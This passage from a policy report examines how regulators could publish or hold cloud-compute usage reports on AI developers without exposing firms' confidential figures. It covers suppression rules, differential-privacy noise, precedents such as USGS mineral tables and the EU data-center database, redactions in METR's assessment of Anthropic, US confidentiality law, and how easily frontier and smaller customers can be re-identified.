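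The total also passes the p% rule. The rule requires the other three developers' combined capacity to be at least 15 percent of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, or 0.26 million, and they had 2.80 million. If Google DeepMind subtracted its own capacity from the total, it would learn only that OpenAI had at most 4.54 million, about 2.6 times the true figure.

But Google DeepMind also has outside information about the other three firms. An extension called the (p,q) rule accounts for this by assuming the intruder can estimate the remainder to within q percent. The office then withholds the total if the remainder is less than p/q times the largest firm's figure. Judging by Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges, an outsider could estimate the combined capacity of Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI to within about 24 percent, provided that errors in the three estimates are independent. The required remainder rises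 to 1.1 million H100e, still well below the three firms' combined 2.80 million. The office would withhold the total only if Google DeepMind could estimate that combined capacity to within about 9 percent.

Google DeepMind would still learn something about OpenAI's capacity from a total that passed. Outsiders can already estimate that capacity to within about 27 percent. Combining their estimate with the exact total would narrow the error to roughly 22 percent, a change OpenAI would probably not mind much.

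The protection weakens as other firms disclose more. sdcTools describes a total with 100 contributors, of which 99 are listed companies that publish their figures. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the last one. Frontier AI is moving in that direction, since SpaceX and Anthropic now file public accounts and OpenAI has announced its power capacity. If every developer except Meta disclosed its H100e to within 5 percent, a reader with the total could estimate Meta's capacity to within about 14 percent, compared with about 52 percent from today's public estimates.

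Totals over fewer firms hide each firm less well. Alder AI has 100,000 of the 140,000 chips in its provider's merged report, and two smaller customers have 20,000 each. The total passes at p = 15, because 20,000 chips remain after subtracting Alder's and one small customer's, and the rule requires at least 15,000. One of the small customers could subtract its own chips and estimate Alder's at 120,000, which is 20 percent too high. If it also knew that the other small customer had between 15,000 and 25,000, it could place Alder between 95,000 and 105,000. A merged report with three customers, one of them very large, therefore protects the large one only from readers who know little about the others.

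### Tables by chip, provider, state and quarter

Authorities seldom want just one number. They might ask how much capacity depends on a particular chip supplier or is located in each state, and each breakdown leaves fewer firms contributing to each figure.

The table below divides the five developers' capacity by chip type. It assumes that Google DeepMind used only Google's TPUs and that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI used only Nvidia chips. Anthropic's 600,000 H100e of Trainium is in the middle of the range that the evidence about Amazon's sites suggests, and the split of its other chips is invented.

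| Chip | Contributors (H100e) | Total | Result at p = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI 1,743,000; Meta 996,000; SpaceXAI 615,000; Anthropic 290,000 | 3,644,000 | Passes |
| Google TPU | Google DeepMind 1,583,000; Anthropic 300,000 | 1,883,000 | Fails: two contributors |
| Amazon Trainium | Anthropic 600,000 | 600,000 | Fails: one contributor |
| All chips | All five developers | 6,127,000 | Passes |

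The Trainium total is Anthropic's own figure. Anthropic could subtract its 300,000 TPUs from the TPU total to learn the exact size of Google DeepMind's fleet, which outsiders can now only estimate at between about 1.0 and 2.5 million.

A table of outside customers by provider has the same problem. Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have two of the five developers as known customers, so a total for any of these providers would fail the minimum count if it covered only those developers. Google and CoreWeave have three each, so their totals might pass, depending on the customers' relative sizes. Adding smaller customers would increase the count but barely change the remainder. In the Indiana example, protecting Anthropic at p = 15 would require the small developers, excluding the largest of them, to have 70,500 H100e in total, but all of them together have only 20,000.

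Dividing the figures by quarter does less harm when they describe fleets than when they describe very large training runs, because the same five developers contribute to the fleet total every quarter. Only three runs above 10^26 FLOP are publicly known, from two developers, so a quarterly total of such runs could easily have one contributor or none. If one of those developers had just released a new model, rivals could guess whose run the figure described.

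### Subtraction and the figures that have to disappear with it

Readers can sometimes recover a withheld figure by subtraction. In an example from sdcTools, an economic sector produces 56,600 in total, and an office withholds the unsafe figure for one of its three subsectors. The other two produce 47,600 and 8,002, so the missing figure must be 998. To prevent this, the office has to withhold a second subsector's figure too, even though that figure is safe to publish by itself. Statisticians call this secondary or complementary suppression.

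The TPU and Trainium figures in the chip table fail the tests, but withholding both isn't enough. Anyone can subtract the Nvidia figure from the overall total to get their sum, 2,483,000 H100e. Google knows its own 1,583,000 and, as Anthropic's supplier, probably knows that Anthropic rents another 300,000 H100e of TPUs. Subtracting both leaves 600,000 H100e, which is exactly Anthropic's use of Amazon's chips. To prevent this, the office would also have to withhold the Nvidia figure, which passes every test, and publish only the overall total.

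An office can sometimes publish a figure it would otherwise withhold if the firm gives permission, which statisticians call a waiver. If Anthropic let the office publish the Trainium figure, the office would need to withhold only the other two rows, TPU and Nvidia. A reader could work out the sum of those two, but all five developers contribute to it, and it passes the disclosure test.

A reader can often set limits on withheld figures even without recovering them exactly. Suppose two providers operate in two states, and the office publishes only the totals, shown here in H100e with the proportions of an example from sdcTools:

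| | Texas | Ohio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | withheld | withheld | 700,000 |
| Provider B | withheld | withheld | 300,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |

Provider B has 300,000 in all, so it can account for at most half of the capacity in Texas. Provider A must then have between 300,000 and 600,000 there. Before publishing a table like this, an office has to check that these intervals are wide enough to protect the firms. For large tables, this check requires software because every published row and column adds an equation.

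A reader can also subtract totals from separate publications. Suppose one authority publishes the combined capacity of all developers with more than 500,000 H100e, and another does the same for those above 750,000. The totals are 6,127,000 and 5,512,000. Each passes the tests, but the difference is 615,000, SpaceXAI's exact capacity. Neither authority would find the problem by checking its own total, so they would have to coordinate before publishing. The same problem could arise if one authority raised its threshold and published totals under both definitions.

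### Noise for five firms

Adding a random number, called noise, to a total prevents anyone from recovering a firm's exact figure by subtraction. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. It requires that including or removing any one firm change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a privacy parameter that the publisher chooses. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

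The noise added to a total has to be large enough to cover the most that one firm could contribute. A developer's fleet has no natural limit, so the authority has to set a cap and count any larger fleet as equal to the cap. For December 2025, a cap of 2.5 million H100e would be sensible because it is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind. Laplace noise, a common choice, is usually close to zero but occasionally very large. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is √2 × cap / ε.

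With ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 3.5 million H100e, or 58 percent of the true total. There is even a 4 percent chance that the published total would be negative. Weaker settings give more accurate results:

| ε | Standard deviation (H100e) | Share of the true total | Noise stays within this range 90% of the time | Highest probability a reader could reach from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
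| 1 | 3.54 million | 58% | ±5.76 million | 73% |
| 2 | 1.77 million | 29% | ±2.88 million | 88% |
| 5 | 0.71 million | 12% | ±1.15 million | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 million | 6% | ±0.58 million | 99.995% |

The last column shows a worst case, in which a reader knows every other firm's figure and tries to decide whether a firm at the cap is in the data.

However, OpenAI might want to hide how much compute it uses, even though it has no need to hide that it uses a lot. The privacy guarantee is stronger for smaller differences between possible amounts. Suppose a rival thinks OpenAI is equally likely to have 1.5 million or 2 million H100e. The gap is a fifth of the cap, so at ε = 5 the noisy total could change the odds by a factor of at most e, and the rival could become at most 73 percent sure of either amount. At ε = 10, the limit is 88 percent. A setting that looks too risky in the table could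 therefore be acceptable for compute totals.

The noisy total might still not be worth publishing. Adding up Epoch AI's estimates already gives the five developers' total to within about 1.1 million H100e, with 90 percent confidence, if the errors are independent. An official total at ε = 5 would be about as accurate, and one at ε = 1 would have about five times the error. Analysts could combine the official figure with their own estimates, but it would add little at the stronger privacy settings.

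This difficulty comes from the small number of firms, not the amount of compute. If the same 6.13 million H100e belonged to about 6,000 companies with 1,000 each, a cap of 2,000 per company would be ample, and at ε = 1 the noise would typically be about 0.05 percent of the total. Growth in the leaders' fleets doesn't help, because the cap has to rise with them. Publishing more often weakens the protection, because four quarterly totals at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 4, and a reader can average out some of the noise if the fleets change slowly.

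The US Census Bureau has tested differential privacy on County Business Patterns, its annual statistics on local businesses. The Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* describes the test tables. The Bureau set a total privacy budget of 12.058 on another scale, called rho. Under the usual conversion, this guarantee is weaker than any in the table above, although the Bureau had to spread the budget over a great many figures. It then added a second round of noise to protect establishments in cells with few contributors.

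The Bureau has also used a simpler method, multiplying each establishment's figures by a random factor before adding them up. This changes many published figures by at most a few percentage points. Errors that small would do little to hide an AI developer that is alone in its cell, because the published figure would still be much more accurate than outsiders' estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets.

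The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis can no longer use either of these methods. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, forbids them to add noise to any statistical product. Under the order, they should instead publish less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and withhold figures only as a last resort. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Census officials take the ban to include formal methods such as differential privacy, but still allow random rounding.

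The officials cited public trust, because noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, objected in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing useful tools doesn't remove the underlying trade-offs. With five firms, noise couldn't offer both strong privacy and a useful total anyway. The order wouldn't bind the Commerce Department's export-control office if that office published compute totals. But it describes any use of noise as inconsistent with the Department's policies, so the office would probably avoid noise.

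### Official statistics on industries with few producers

Many industries have only a few large companies, and statistical offices usually respond by withholding figures. In its business tables, the Census Bureau replaces unsafe figures, and any others that a reader could use to recover them, with the letter D. It leaves the higher-level totals unchanged. Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already relied on withholding, so the noise ban doesn't affect them, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Quarterly Financial Report is returning to withholding, and the Bureau is still looking for alternatives for County Business Patterns.

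In its Economic Census, the Census Bureau may publish the number of establishments even where it withholds their sales, because it doesn't consider a count a disclosure. Publishing counts would be riskier for compute. A row for Indiana showing one customer and a withheld figure would confirm that somebody rents a large cluster there, and most people who follow the industry would know who.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes yearly figures on minerals, some of which only a few US companies produce or process. In its tungsten table, USGS (2026) gives imports and exports but withholds consumption and industry stocks for each of the last five years, marking them W. It also withholds the amount of recycled tungsten to protect company data. It reports only that the country imports "more than 50 percent" of the tungsten it consumes.

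The vague percentage keeps readers from calculating exact consumption. In 2025 the country imported about 11,700 metric tons of tungsten and exported about 4,700, for net imports of 7,000. If USGS had reported import reliance of exactly 70 percent, a reader could have calculated consumption of 10,000 tons and attributed the other 3,000 mainly to domestic recyclers. Because USGS reported only "more than 50 percent", consumption could be anywhere from 7,000 to 14,000 tons, ignoring changes in stocks. USGS's *Tungsten in December 2025*, a monthly survey, also withholds consumption and stocks, so readers can't rebuild the yearly figures from the monthly ones.

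Readers can learn part of a withheld number from a description of it. USGS (2026) reported that US lithium production had increased, but withheld the amount to protect company data. If an industry has one dominant producer, readers can infer something about that company from the direction of change alone. If a 2025 report had stated that Trainium use by large developers fell the previous quarter, readers would have known that Anthropic had cut back.

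Applying the standard rules everywhere can hide most of a table. According to sdcTools, they would hide a very large proportion of the detailed figures on foreign trade, so European offices traditionally protect only the companies that ask for it. An authority could take the same approach with a compute table, but one request from a leading developer would often remove several figures.

The closest precedent for compute totals is the EU's database on data centers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power capacity, energy use and water use every year. National governments see the reports for their own territory and the Commission sees all of them, but both must keep data on individual sites confidential. The public gets totals and averages for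 each country and for the EU.

The regulation's privacy test is weak. Averages for a type or size of data center require at least three sites, but all three could belong to one company. The regulation states no minimum for a country's totals, and it has no dominance rule. It also requires publication of the number of sites in each size category, which helps a reader estimate a large site's capacity by subtracting the smaller ones from the total. Suppose a small country has nine data centers of 0.5 to 1 megawatt each and one above 10 megawatts. If the published total is 109 megawatts, the nine small sites account for 4.5 to 9 megawatts, so the large one must have between 100 and 104.5. With OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips, that would be about 89,000 to 93,000 H100e.

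Low compliance makes such calculations less reliable. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported in April that only about 770 data centers, 36 percent of those covered, had filed reports. A reader often can't be sure that a particular site is in the total.

Schmidt and Joyner also traced the confidentiality clause to early 2024, when Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope proposed the same new article, which the Commission included almost word for word in its final text. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Several legal scholars told the reporters that the blanket clause probably breaks EU rules on access to environmental information, and one argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection.

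The EU now plans to publish some information about individual sites. The law firm Linklaters summarizes the July draft of the plan in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Public labels would grade each data center from A to G on its energy and water use, starting in August 2027. The Commission approved the scheme in September, subject to a two-month review by the European Parliament and Council, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. The labels would also show details such as where a site's energy comes from and whether it is ready to reuse its waste heat, but Linklaters does not list computing capacity as one of them.

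## What protection remains once the firm is recognized

Working out which firm a coded report describes usually does little harm by itself. Most of the harm comes from attribute disclosure, which happens when the reader learns something about the firm that outside information didn't already show.

### What a report would add

Outsiders know much more about some attributes of a firm's compute than about others.

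| Attribute | What outsiders know now | What a rival could do with the exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | OpenAI's to within about 30 percent, Anthropic's less well | Estimate the largest run the firm could start next |
| Chip mix | Suppliers' names, rough proportions | Judge the firm's costs and its dependence on one supplier |
| Start and end of a run | Very little | Predict the launch of the next model |
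| Compute used | Rough estimates for older models, little for recent ones | Work out what the model cost and how good the firm's methods are |
| Interruptions | Very little | Spot a delay or an unreliable cluster |
| Division between training and serving | Averages over six months or a year | Estimate profit margins and notice shortages |

It is hard for a developer to keep its total capacity and chip mix private because its suppliers know them too. SpaceX disclosed one of its contracts with Anthropic in a filing while Anthropic's own filing was still sealed, as Smalera noted in *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

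The dates of a training run are more useful to a rival. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, to be open about how they did so, and to give governments the details too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025) reviewed what such a promise might cover in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* Belfield wrote that companies may regard the expected start and end of a run as sensitive because competitors could infer release dates from them and change their own plans to launch first. The dates lose most of that value once the model is on sale.

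Training runs are interrupted when hardware fails or engineers stop them to fix something. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, but few developers publish such numbers. A provider might notice a long stoppage because the chips would sit idle. A rival who saw a three-week gap in a competitor's run could guess that the competitor's next model would be late, but not whether the gap was due to a broken network or a change of plan.

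Monthly figures on training and serving would show when a firm took chips from research to meet customer demand. Such shifts are not visible in the half-year averages in Anthropic's accounts.

Developers have become less open about how much compute they use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found them most opaque about training data, training compute, and how people use the finished models. AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. That run was less than a hundredth the size of frontier runs, so even a small developer may see a reason to withhold the number.

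### What Anthropic redacted

The best recent evidence of what a leading developer considers sensitive comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they saw metrics on the stages of training, the compute used in each, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

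Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It let METR publish the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

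None of those items is a count of chips. Anthropic seems to worry most about showing how efficiently it turns compute into better models. A provider report couldn't contain that directly, but it could help a rival calculate it. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for the amount of computation that a model's performance would have required with some fixed, older set of methods. Between two models,

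growth in effective compute = growth in actual compute × improvement in methods

Suppose Alder AI, the invented developer in Texas, trained its last model with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Benchmark scores suggest that its new model performs as well as the old methods would have with 20 times as much compute. If a leaked report shows that the new run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the old figure, the rival can divide 20 by 4 and conclude that Alder's methods have become five times as efficient. The estimate would be rough because benchmark scores only loosely indicate effective compute.

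Anthropic has withheld this kind of number before. In 2025 it gave METR an estimate of how much effective compute had grown for Claude Opus 4, but left the figure out of the public version of a risk report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR called that redaction appropriate and agreed that the removed details would plausibly benefit Anthropic's competitors.

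Redactions are imperfect evidence, because a company may also want to hide what is merely embarrassing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it. Its earlier judgments of Anthropic's redactions were mostly favorable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that publishing any of five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without telling the public much more about the risk, though part of one passage could have been published with little harm.

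Redaction affected other assessments less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment was about the speed of research, which the companies compete on.

### Measures that don't depend on anonymity

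An authority can protect a firm that everyone recognizes by limiting what the record contains and who reads it.

Collecting fewer attributes is the simplest protection. To check whether a run crossed a compute threshold, an authority needs to know the customer, the total compute and roughly when the run took place. It doesn't need the chip mix or a log of interruptions, and nobody can steal these from its files if it never collects them. If it needed more details after an accident, it could ask the provider, as long as the law required the provider to keep the records.

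Reporting in broad bands, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, hides the exact figure but can mislead when the true value is near a boundary. Anthropic wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A regulator that published bands would similarly hide how close a run of 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP was to the 10^26 boundary.

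Delaying publication works well for facts that lose their value, such as the end date of a run. It works less well for facts about a firm's efficiency or its reliance on one supplier, which a rival could still use a year later.

Restricting access limits who sees the full record. For security measures, Belfield proposed that a company tell the public only that its protection met its commitments, and give the details to its home government. For dates and compute, Belfield saw substantial public benefits from openness as well as commercial costs, and did not decide which were greater. But these details reveal more together than separately. Belfield recommended that governments compare a run's duration, compute and amount of data with the capability the developer expects, since the four should be roughly consistent. A rival could use the same relationships to estimate whichever one was missing.

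Belfield also argued that information shared with the public or a government should not raise antitrust concerns, unlike information passed privately among selected competitors. Sending customer data through the authority would therefore be safer than having providers exchange it directly, as Egan and Heim proposed.

Under the last option, the provider keeps the record and answers a set question, such as "Did any customer exceed 10^26 FLOP last quarter?" The authority would have to trust the answer or inspect a sample of records. Heim and colleagues thought that, with more research, providers could offer "confidential computing" services that let customers prove facts about their work without revealing sensitive data.

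The authority must fix the questions in advance. If it could choose a new threshold each time, a few yes-or-no answers would reveal the number. If the number is known to lie within a tenfold range, each well-chosen question halves that range on a logarithmic scale. After five questions, the top of the range is only about 7 percent above the bottom (10^(1/32) ≈ 1.07).

### An exact report and a late band

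In this example, Alder's training run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and ended on April 30, 2026, and a rival recognizes Alder from either of two versions of the report. The first version gives the run's exact size and end date, and leaks on May 1. The second gives only a range of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and an end date in the first half of the year, and the authority publishes it on October 31. Costs are calculated at 40 percent efficiency and $1.70 per H100-hour.

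| What the rival can work out | Exact report, May 1 | Tenfold band, October 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | About $350 million | $120 million to $1.2 billion |
| Improvement in Alder's methods | About fivefold | Between 1.5-fold and 15-fold |
| Timing of the launch | Training is over, so a launch may be near | Little, since the model is probably out |

The rival might learn nothing about the run's size from the official band if its own analysts had already made a narrower estimate, such as 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

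The authority loses a great deal if it too has to wait six months for the band. By then customers may have been using the model all summer, and testers who could have prepared for it in April will have had no warning. A band can also hide a declaration that is too low. Suppose Alder had declared only 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to a regulator. The authority could detect this with an exact figure from the provider, but a tenfold band would be consistent with the declaration. However, the provider would have to measure how heavily the chips were used. Otherwise its figure would be too high, and the authority couldn't tell an honest customer from one that had declared too little.

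A sensible compromise would be to tell the authority as soon as a run crosses the threshold, let a few officials see the measured total, and give everyone else only a range, after a delay.

### The law on named business information

Confidentiality law protects a record whether or not it contains a name, so it matters most to firms that a code can't hide.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty extends to the technical documentation that the Commission can request from developers of general-purpose models, which includes training time and compute. The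 Commission may still share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable agreements. Article 78 covers only information obtained under the Act, so a future law on provider reports would need to adopt it or include a similar provision.

In the United States, anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from outside the government. For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on each store's food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps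 it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

Most of a provider report would probably meet that standard if the authority promised confidentiality, but a figure the developer had already announced would not. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency must generally also foresee some harm from release before it can withhold information. A 1987 executive order requires that before agencies release commercial information, they notify the company that submitted it. For a provider report, that company is the cloud provider, so a reporting rule should require notice to the developer as well.

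Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold information. The Trade Secrets Act requires it to, by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authorization. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act lists a firm's "identity" and its "confidential statistical data" among the information it protects, so it can cover both the name and the numbers. It doesn't apply to a cloud company's staff or to a newspaper that receives a leak. Another law or a valid regulation can also authorize disclosure.

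These laws control what officials may release, but they do not prevent theft, such as a foreign intelligence service breaking into the database. Confidential figures also leak from companies themselves. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which showed that close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft.

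### Whether the authority needs the name

An authority can't question, inspect or fine a customer it knows only as K-417. If it needs the name to do its job, hiding the name from it seems pointless.

Analysts, technicians and contractors would all have access to the authority's working database, and most of them would have no reason to know which firm was which. If only a few officials could use the key that links codes to firm names, an analyst could check coded records against the threshold and ask for a name only when a training run crossed it. A thief who copied the coded file would lack the key, and an employee who searched for "Anthropic" out of curiosity would find nothing.

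Much less of this protection remains for a firm that readers can recognize. Every frontier-scale run crosses the threshold, so officials would look up the name every time. The curious employee could sort the file by size and look at the top few rows. An authority might log everyone who used the key, but someone who recognized Anthropic without the key would not appear in the log. A thief could pass the coded file to analysts who know the industry, and they would probably match the largest records to firms well enough for a competitor to use the figures.

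Separate storage still protects people after a company is recognized. Recognition doesn't reveal the home addresses and identity numbers that Egan and Heim would have providers collect, so keeping those details with the key, away from the compute figures, would help a well-known developer as much as an obscure one.

Codes could leave a recognizable firm worse off if officials treated coded records as anonymous. They might send the records to more offices, keep them longer or release them on request, whereas they would have restricted the same figures if the firm were named. The authority should therefore handle a coded record of a frontier-scale run as if it named the firm.

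## Whether privacy designs mainly protect smaller customers

Codes and totals do little to hide the leading developers, but they might still be worth having for everyone else. Compute providers' customers fall roughly into three groups:

| | Frontier developers | One step below | Smaller customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | OpenAI, Anthropic | Mistral, national AI projects | Startups, universities, ordinary companies |
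| Largest training run | Above 10^26 FLOP | Around 10^25 FLOP | Well below 10^25 FLOP |
| Similar firms | Two to five | Dozens, but few in any one country | Hundreds or thousands |
| What outsiders already know | Capacity, suppliers, spending, many sites | Some deals and published models | Usually nothing |

### Why small customers are easier to hide

The market below the largest companies is big and still growing. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Nvidia had $89 billion of data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, accounted for $49 billion. The other $40 billion came from businesses, industry and "neoclouds", younger cloud companies that mainly rent out Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's four or five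 largest customers have made up about half of its data-center revenue since 2024, so the rest of the market has grown about as fast as they have. Frontier developers still use some of those chips, because CoreWeave, a neocloud, rents to OpenAI and Meta.

A startup might rent 64 chips to adapt an existing model, file no public accounts and need no permit. No one could distinguish it from the data center's other tenants in a satellite image. A reader trying to identify the startup behind a coded record couldn't even list the candidates.

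Small customers can sometimes be identified too. University researchers often state in their papers which chips they used and for how many hours, and a reader could compare those figures with a coded record. A small customer is also more exposed at a small provider, where it may be the only customer of its size.

### An example with 2,000 customers

Suppose an authority holds coded records on 2,000 smaller customers. Each record gives the customer's chip type (one of 5), region (one of 10) and size band (one of 5). That makes 250 possible combinations, with an average of 8 customers in each. A reader who knew a startup's chip, region and size would typically still find several matching records.

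If each customer were equally likely to fall into any cell, fewer than one of the 2,000 would be alone on average. Real demand is more uneven. Suppose customers split 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 percent across chip types; 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 percent across size bands, from smallest to largest; and 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 percent across regions. If the three attributes are independent, the expected number of customers in a cell, λ, is 2,000 times the product of its three shares. The expected number of customers alone in that cell is about λ × e^(−λ). Adding this up over all 250 cells gives an expected 38 customers who are alone in their cells.

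Half of those 38 are in the two largest size bands, which contain only 5 percent of the customers. In the largest band, about 8 of the 20 customers are alone, compared with about 3 of the 1,200 in the smallest.

Now add the five frontier developers, in a size band of their own, with the same shares for chips and regions. Each has a 79 percent chance of being alone. The table shows what happens if the authority drops one attribute:

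| Attributes in the record | Smaller customers alone, out of 2,000 | Chance that a given frontier developer is alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, region and size | 38 | 79% |
| Chip and size | 1 | 27% |
| Region and size | 4 | 50% |
| Chip and region | 2 | Under 1% |

Dropping the region protects nearly all the smaller customers. It helps the frontier developers much less, because even those that share a cell share it with at most four others. Only dropping the size hides them well, by mixing them in with the 2,000 other customers. But the authority then couldn't tell which customers had crossed a compute threshold, which is the main reason for collecting the records.

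These numbers understate the difference between the groups. A small customer that is alone in its cell is still anonymous to a reader who doesn't know which chips it rents or where, but much of that information is already public for a frontier developer.

### The effect of the threshold

A code doesn't protect smaller customers if the authority never receives a report about them. Under the high threshold that Egan and Heim proposed, the scheme would affect only "a small number of customers" at a few US providers. They expected most customers to fall far below or far above the threshold. The coded records would then all describe the firms that are easiest to recognize.

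The threshold therefore determines who could benefit from a code. The table gives the number of H100s that would reach each threshold in 100 days at 40 percent efficiency, and the rental cost at $1.70 per chip-hour, roughly what OpenAI paid in 2025:

| Threshold | H100s for 100 days | Rental cost | Who appears in the reports | Who gains from a code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $120 million | Frontier developers and a few others | Hardly anyone |
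| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $12 million | Dozens of developers | Some of those one step below |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $1.2 million | Also many startups and some universities | Most of the smaller customers |

A low reporting threshold exposes startups to a risk of re-identification, which codes then reduce. A startup in a coded report is still slightly more exposed than one in no report, so codes justify lowering the threshold only if the authority has a use for the extra records.

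Even under a high threshold, codes can help small customers if the rules require providers to keep records on everyone. Egan and Heim suggested light identity checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for those at the frontier. Storing the names separately from the usage figures would then protect thousands of customers whose records never reach the government.

The US export rule of November 2026 already requires data centers to know about small customers. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, its limit of about 760 H100s seems to apply to Chinese customers' combined use, so an operator can't safely ignore who owns even a small customer. An earlier rule, from January 2026, required buyers of certain chips in China to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Federal Register.

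### Developers one step below the frontier

Developers that train models with around 10^25 FLOP may have the most to lose from a coded report. The argument is that few other developers resemble them, and that outsiders know less about them, so each report reveals more. Nobody seems to have measured the harm.

Dozens of companies could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but a few details are enough to tell them apart. If 50 candidates were spread evenly over 10 regions and 5 chip types, each combination of region and chip type would have an average of one firm. National projects are even easier to recognize, because a country rarely has more than one or two. A report of a 10^25 FLOP run by a French developer in a French data center would point to Mistral.

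Outsiders would also learn more from an exact figure for a mid-sized developer than from one for OpenAI, whose fleet they can already estimate to within about 30 percent. If a mid-sized developer has published nothing, outsiders might not know whether it has 1,000 chips or 10,000. A report could also show that it had stopped renting in May, which investors might take as a sign that it was short of money. That could hurt a company raising its next round of funding more than it would hurt OpenAI.

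A recent case supports part of this argument. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a rental at a Norwegian data center run by Nscale, a British neocloud. Nscale's filings for a US share sale did not mention ByteDance directly, but a supporting document listed a significant customer called Spring. Spring, a Singaporean company that had provided 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue, turned out to be a ByteDance subsidiary. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, 2,000 B200s could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about two months. So outsiders can trace a rental of this size, and a small cloud company's largest customer is easy to notice.

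The case is weaker evidence about codes because Nscale gave the subsidiary's real name, which a code would have hidden. ByteDance is also one of the world's largest internet companies, so the case can't show how much a developer of Mistral's size would lose.

There is also evidence against each premise. Mistral, Inflection and Aramco are already on Epoch AI's list for 10^25 FLOP, and the EU's public list of models with systemic risk starts at the same level. A report would add the dates and exact size of a run, but it is already public that the developers on those lists work at this scale. Look-alikes are also becoming more common. Estrada quotes Nvidia's finance chief as saying that nearly 20 AI-native companies now have annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 at the end of last year. Any of them could afford a $12 million training run, though those that build products on other companies'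 models are unlikely to do one.

The argument is strongest for a developer that is the only one of its kind in its country, rents from a small provider and publishes little. Dropping the region and provider from coded reports would help such a developer far more than it would help Anthropic.

### Nvidia's demand for customer lists

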